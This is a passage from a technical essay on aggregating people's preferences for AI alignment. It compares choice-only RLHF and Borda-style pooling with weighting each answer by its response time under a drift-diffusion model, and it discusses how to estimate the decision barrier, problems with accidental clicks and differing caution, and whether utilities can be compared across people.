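| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. A pooled reward model would therefore rank it first, even though it has the lowest average utility.

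The Borda ranking also depends on which pairs people compare, whereas average utility does not. Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' utilities for the answers to 1,519 survey questions, then worked out how the Borda ranking would change if people compared some answers more often than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer could change for 136.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a choice-only method can lose in the worst case. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let β be the Bradley–Terry preference strength between the best and worst possible options. If each person answers once, then for any choice-only method there are populations in which the best achievable average utility is about

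(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times what the method achieves. At β = 5, where someone would choose the best possible option over the worst 99.3% of the time, the factor is 2.5. For large β, ordinary RLHF can be at least about twice as bad as the best choice-only method. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the limit holds for any number of answers, even if the method chooses its questions as it goes. But a developer who knows which groups people belong to can do better, provided that members of a group want similar things. The researchers used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. When they gave different groups different recommendations, the factor for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 to 1.08.

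Linking two answers from the same person also helps. In the first example, if everyone answered twice, 85% of people would give the same answer both times, compared with 53% if everyone had a drift of 0.24. The researcher would then know that the population was divided. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct direct preference optimisation, though only approximately. Many real datasets allow this; MultiPref, for example, links each judgement to an annotator. But if a person chose y twice, her answers would reveal little about whether her drift was −2 or −4, because she would almost always choose y in either case.

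### Weighting each answer by its time

Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah, Baihe Huang and Michael Jordan propose a way to use anonymous answers in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, from May 2026. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its decision time, then take the average:

estimated average utility difference = average of c × w(t).

If everyone has the same barrier a, the weight is

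w(t) = [(a²/t − 1)e^(−a²/2t) + (9a²/t − 1)e^(−9a²/2t) + (25a²/t − 1)e^(−25a²/2t) + …] / [a e^(−a²/2t) − 3a e^(−9a²/2t) + 5a e^(−25a²/2t) − …].

The multipliers 1, 9, 25 and so on are the squares of the odd numbers. For fast answers only the first terms matter, and the weight is close to a/t − 1/a. For slow answers it shrinks exponentially, approaching (2π/a) × e^(−3π²t/8a²). With a barrier of 1, the weights are:

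| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 19 |
| 0.1 s | 9 |
| 0.25 s | 3 |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

For one person with drift v, choice and decision time are independent, so the average of c × w(t) is her mean choice, tanh(av), multiplied by her mean weight. The researchers therefore looked for a weight w(t) whose average is v/tanh(av) for every possible drift, which makes the product exactly v. They prove that the formula for w(t) is the only smooth function that works. Because the average of c × w(t) equals the drift for each person, averaging over people gives the average drift, however much they differ.

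In the first example, people who prefer x have a mean weight of 1.31 and a mean choice of 0.76, which multiply to 1. People who prefer y have a mean weight of 4.00 and a mean choice of −1.00, which multiply to −4. The overall average is −0.5, as it should be.

This correction makes the estimate noisier. The weighted choices in the example have a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the average of 100 answers would have a standard error of 0.31 and the right sign about 95% of the time. The unweighted choices would favour x, the wrong option, about 99% of the time.

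The fastest answers get the largest weights, so accidental clicks can do the most harm. An apparent decision time of 0.02 seconds has a weight of 49. If one answer in 100 were an accidental click on x at that speed, those clicks would cancel the preference for y. If the clicks fell equally on both options, they would not shift the average but would more than triple its variance. A lower limit on decision times would help a great deal. A limit of 0.05 seconds would discard almost no real decisions, since even people with a drift of −4 decide faster than that only about three times in 10,000.

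Annotators could also exploit the weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators already have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda counting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also finds that people can manipulate RLHF based on anonymous answers. With time weights, someone who decided in 0.05 seconds instead of 0.5 seconds would have about 19 times as much influence. Annotators who knew this would have a reason to answer without thinking.

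### Estimating the barrier from the fastest answers

Calculating the weights requires knowing how far away the barrier is. The researcher seldom knows this distance but can estimate it from the fastest answers. Over very short times, noise moves the accumulated evidence much further than drift does, so the timing of the first answers depends mainly on the distance to the barrier.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* turns this into a formula. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all answers. When λ is large, slow answers contribute almost nothing to this average, and −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches the barrier. The differences between people's drifts add a nearly constant error to ln L(λ), so the researchers remove most of it by subtracting the value at 4λ:

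estimated barrier = [ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)] / √(2λ).

λ is set to grow slowly with the number of answers, and is about 28 for 10,000 answers. With that value, the first formula would give an average of about 0.72 for the divided population in the first example, and the second about 0.95, compared with the true barrier of 1. With more data, the estimated barrier and average utility both approach their true values. For linear utility functions, regressing the weighted choices on the differences in the options' features gives the average weight that people put on each feature.

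The barrier estimate is even more sensitive to accidental clicks than the average. In the example, over 95% of L(4λ) comes from the 1.6% of decisions that take less than a tenth of a second. One accidental click at 0.02 seconds among 10,000 answers would lower the estimated barrier from 0.95 to 0.77. The estimated utility difference would then be about −0.4.

Non-decision time causes a larger error in the other direction. If the researcher didn't subtract 0.3 seconds of reading and clicking, the estimated barrier would rise from 0.95 to about 4.3, and more data would increase the error because λ grows with the number of answers. An appendix to the paper solves this by also calculating L(9λ) to separate the barrier from the non-decision time. But this correction assumes that every answer has the same non-decision time, and it relies on even faster decisions.

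For comparisons of long chatbot answers, the researchers suggest adding reading difficulty as another feature of the options. This does not seem to solve the problem, because a feature changes the drift, which pushes the accumulated evidence towards one option, whereas reading two long texts delays the answer whichever one the person prefers.

### Tests with simulated and real answers

The researchers first simulated answers with a barrier of 1.25. In one experiment, people's drifts for a single pair of options averaged 0.25 and were drawn from two different distributions. In another, the options had four features, and the weight people put on each varied according to one of four distributions. The datasets contained between 1,000 and 10 million answers, and the researchers repeated each test 50 times. As the datasets grew, the choice-only method's error eventually stopped falling, even though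 the method used the true barrier. The weighted method's error kept falling, and it was only moderately higher with an estimated barrier than with the true one.

The choice-only error can be small when people do not differ much. In one simulation, the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, and the choice-only estimate would settle at 0.22 instead of the true average of 0.25. Because weighted choices are noisy, the weighted method would need about 2,000 answers to beat the choice-only estimate, even with a known barrier. It needs far fewer in the 70–30 example, where the choice-only estimate has the wrong sign.

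The real-data test used the choices between sooner and later payments that Amasino and colleagues collected. After excluding two people who always gave the same kind of answer, the researchers had 13,793 choices by 98 participants. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and averaged the weights for money and delay across participants. Then they removed the participants' identities, drew random samples of up to 5,000 answers, and checked how well each method recovered the average weights.

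Cosine similarity measures the match and is 1 when two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportion. The choice-only method levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, an error of 6 or 7 degrees in direction. The method with response times reached about 0.998, an error of about 4 degrees. Response times therefore improved the match, but pooling choices alone already came close.

The target in this test was itself estimated from choices. It shows what a researcher could learn by knowing who gave each answer, but it is not an independent measure of how much people valued the payments. Because a Bradley–Terry utility is proportional to the barrier, the target also gave more influence to cautious people. Some participants chose so consistently that their best-fitting weights would have been infinite. The researchers had to add a penalty to keep the weights finite, and this penalty partly determined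 how much those participants counted. The analysis also did not subtract non-decision time from the recorded response times, so it was not a good test of the barrier estimate.

### When some people are more cautious

The method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which is surely false for real people and can cause serious errors. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves in an appendix that when barriers differ, the estimated barrier approaches the lowest one in the population. This happens because the least cautious people give the fastest answers. With the barrier set that low, the method treats everyone else's caution as weak preference.

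Suppose half the people prefer x with a drift of 1 and a barrier of 2, and the other half prefer y with a drift of −0.5 and a barrier of 1. The true average drift is +0.25, in favour of x. With enough data, the researcher would estimate a barrier of 1 and use the corresponding weights. The people who prefer x are more cautious and take so long that their answers would get very small weights, so their drift of 1 would count as only 0.14. The estimated average would be −0.18, in favour of y. The choices alone would have been a better guide here, since about 63% of them are for x.

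Caution differs systematically between groups. Older adults tend to have higher barriers, so this method would usually give their preferences too little influence. The paper suggests estimating a separate barrier for each observed group, such as people who used the same interface or did the same type of task. That should help if caution is similar within each group. According to the paper, one answer per person is not enough to learn an arbitrary mixture of barriers. If people answer several questions, their consistency gives some information about their own barriers, but each person's answers are then linked.

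### Adapting to each new person

Averaging people's preferences is unnecessary if a chatbot can adapt to each user. The method Sun and colleagues tried on food gambles adapts to each person using a few examples of their choices.

The impossibility proof covers only the simplified network described earlier, a one-layer linear-attention model. In the proof, the options differ on a single feature, always by one unit, and a person puts a weight of θ on that unit. With many choices, the network's average of choice times feature difference approaches tanh(θ/2). To recover θ, the network would have to multiply this average by 2.16 for a person with θ = 1 but by 6.03 for a person with θ = 6, so no fixed multiplier works for both.

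The choices still contain the information, because applying the inverse of the curve, 2 × arctanh, to the mean choice recovers θ exactly. A network with more layers could learn this inverse. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives a quantity that is linear in θ, so response times make the task easier for a linear model.

In simulations, Sun and colleagues trained the linear-attention model and GPT-2 on two kinds of people, then tested both models on those two kinds and on a third that was not in the training data.

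| Model and data | Correct predictions, familiar people | Correct predictions, unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved predictions for unfamiliar people but slightly worsened them for familiar ones. A model trained on data from similar people can make good use of choices alone, and the times may mostly add noise. In the food gambles, response times did not worsen predictions for familiar people, but with eight examples they improved them by only 0.2 percentage points.

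The theoretical guarantee also requires more data than "a few examples" suggests. It assumes that several annotators with identical preferences answer every question, so that the model can divide their average choice by their average response time. A single new user provides only one choice and one time per question, and the ratio of the two has the upward bias described earlier.

### Whether one person's utility is comparable with another's

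A developer who wants one model for everyone still has to weigh people's preferences against one another. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that this problem depends on treating different people's utilities as incomparable, and that if they are comparable, they can be averaged. Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan present response times as a way to measure the strength of preference that averaging requires.

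Drift measures how easily a person can tell two options apart, which is not the same as how much she would benefit from the better one. It is the utility difference relative to the noise in her evidence, and the model sets that noise to 1 for everyone. If two people would benefit equally from x, but one has half as much noise because she knows the subject well, her drift is twice as large and her preference counts double when answers are pooled.

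In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Pooled choices would train the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would badly hurt the few who need them. Response times might correct this if those students chose the information quickly. But a student who had never heard of the grants might hesitate, and her slow answer would count for very little even though she had the most to gain.

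Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not settle whose preferences should prevail. In the first example, 30% of people outweigh the other 70% because they feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the natural target for a single model, but say the choice is a social and political question. They add that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

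The best reply to the comparability objection is that pooling choices has the same problem. A single Bradley–Terry model also assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy, and how Borda counting compares people depends on which questions the researcher asked. Differences in noise may also do less harm than they seem to. If a person's noise is unrelated to which option she prefers and how strongly, it changes the size of the average drift but not its sign, so the average drift still favors the option with the higher average utility.

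That condition fails when the people who know most about a subject also want something different from the rest, as experts often do from beginners. A researcher can check for this by asking some participants how much they know, or how much they would pay for the better option, and seeing whether people with the same stated strength of preference have similar drifts. Willingness to pay is also hard to compare between people, since ten dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one.
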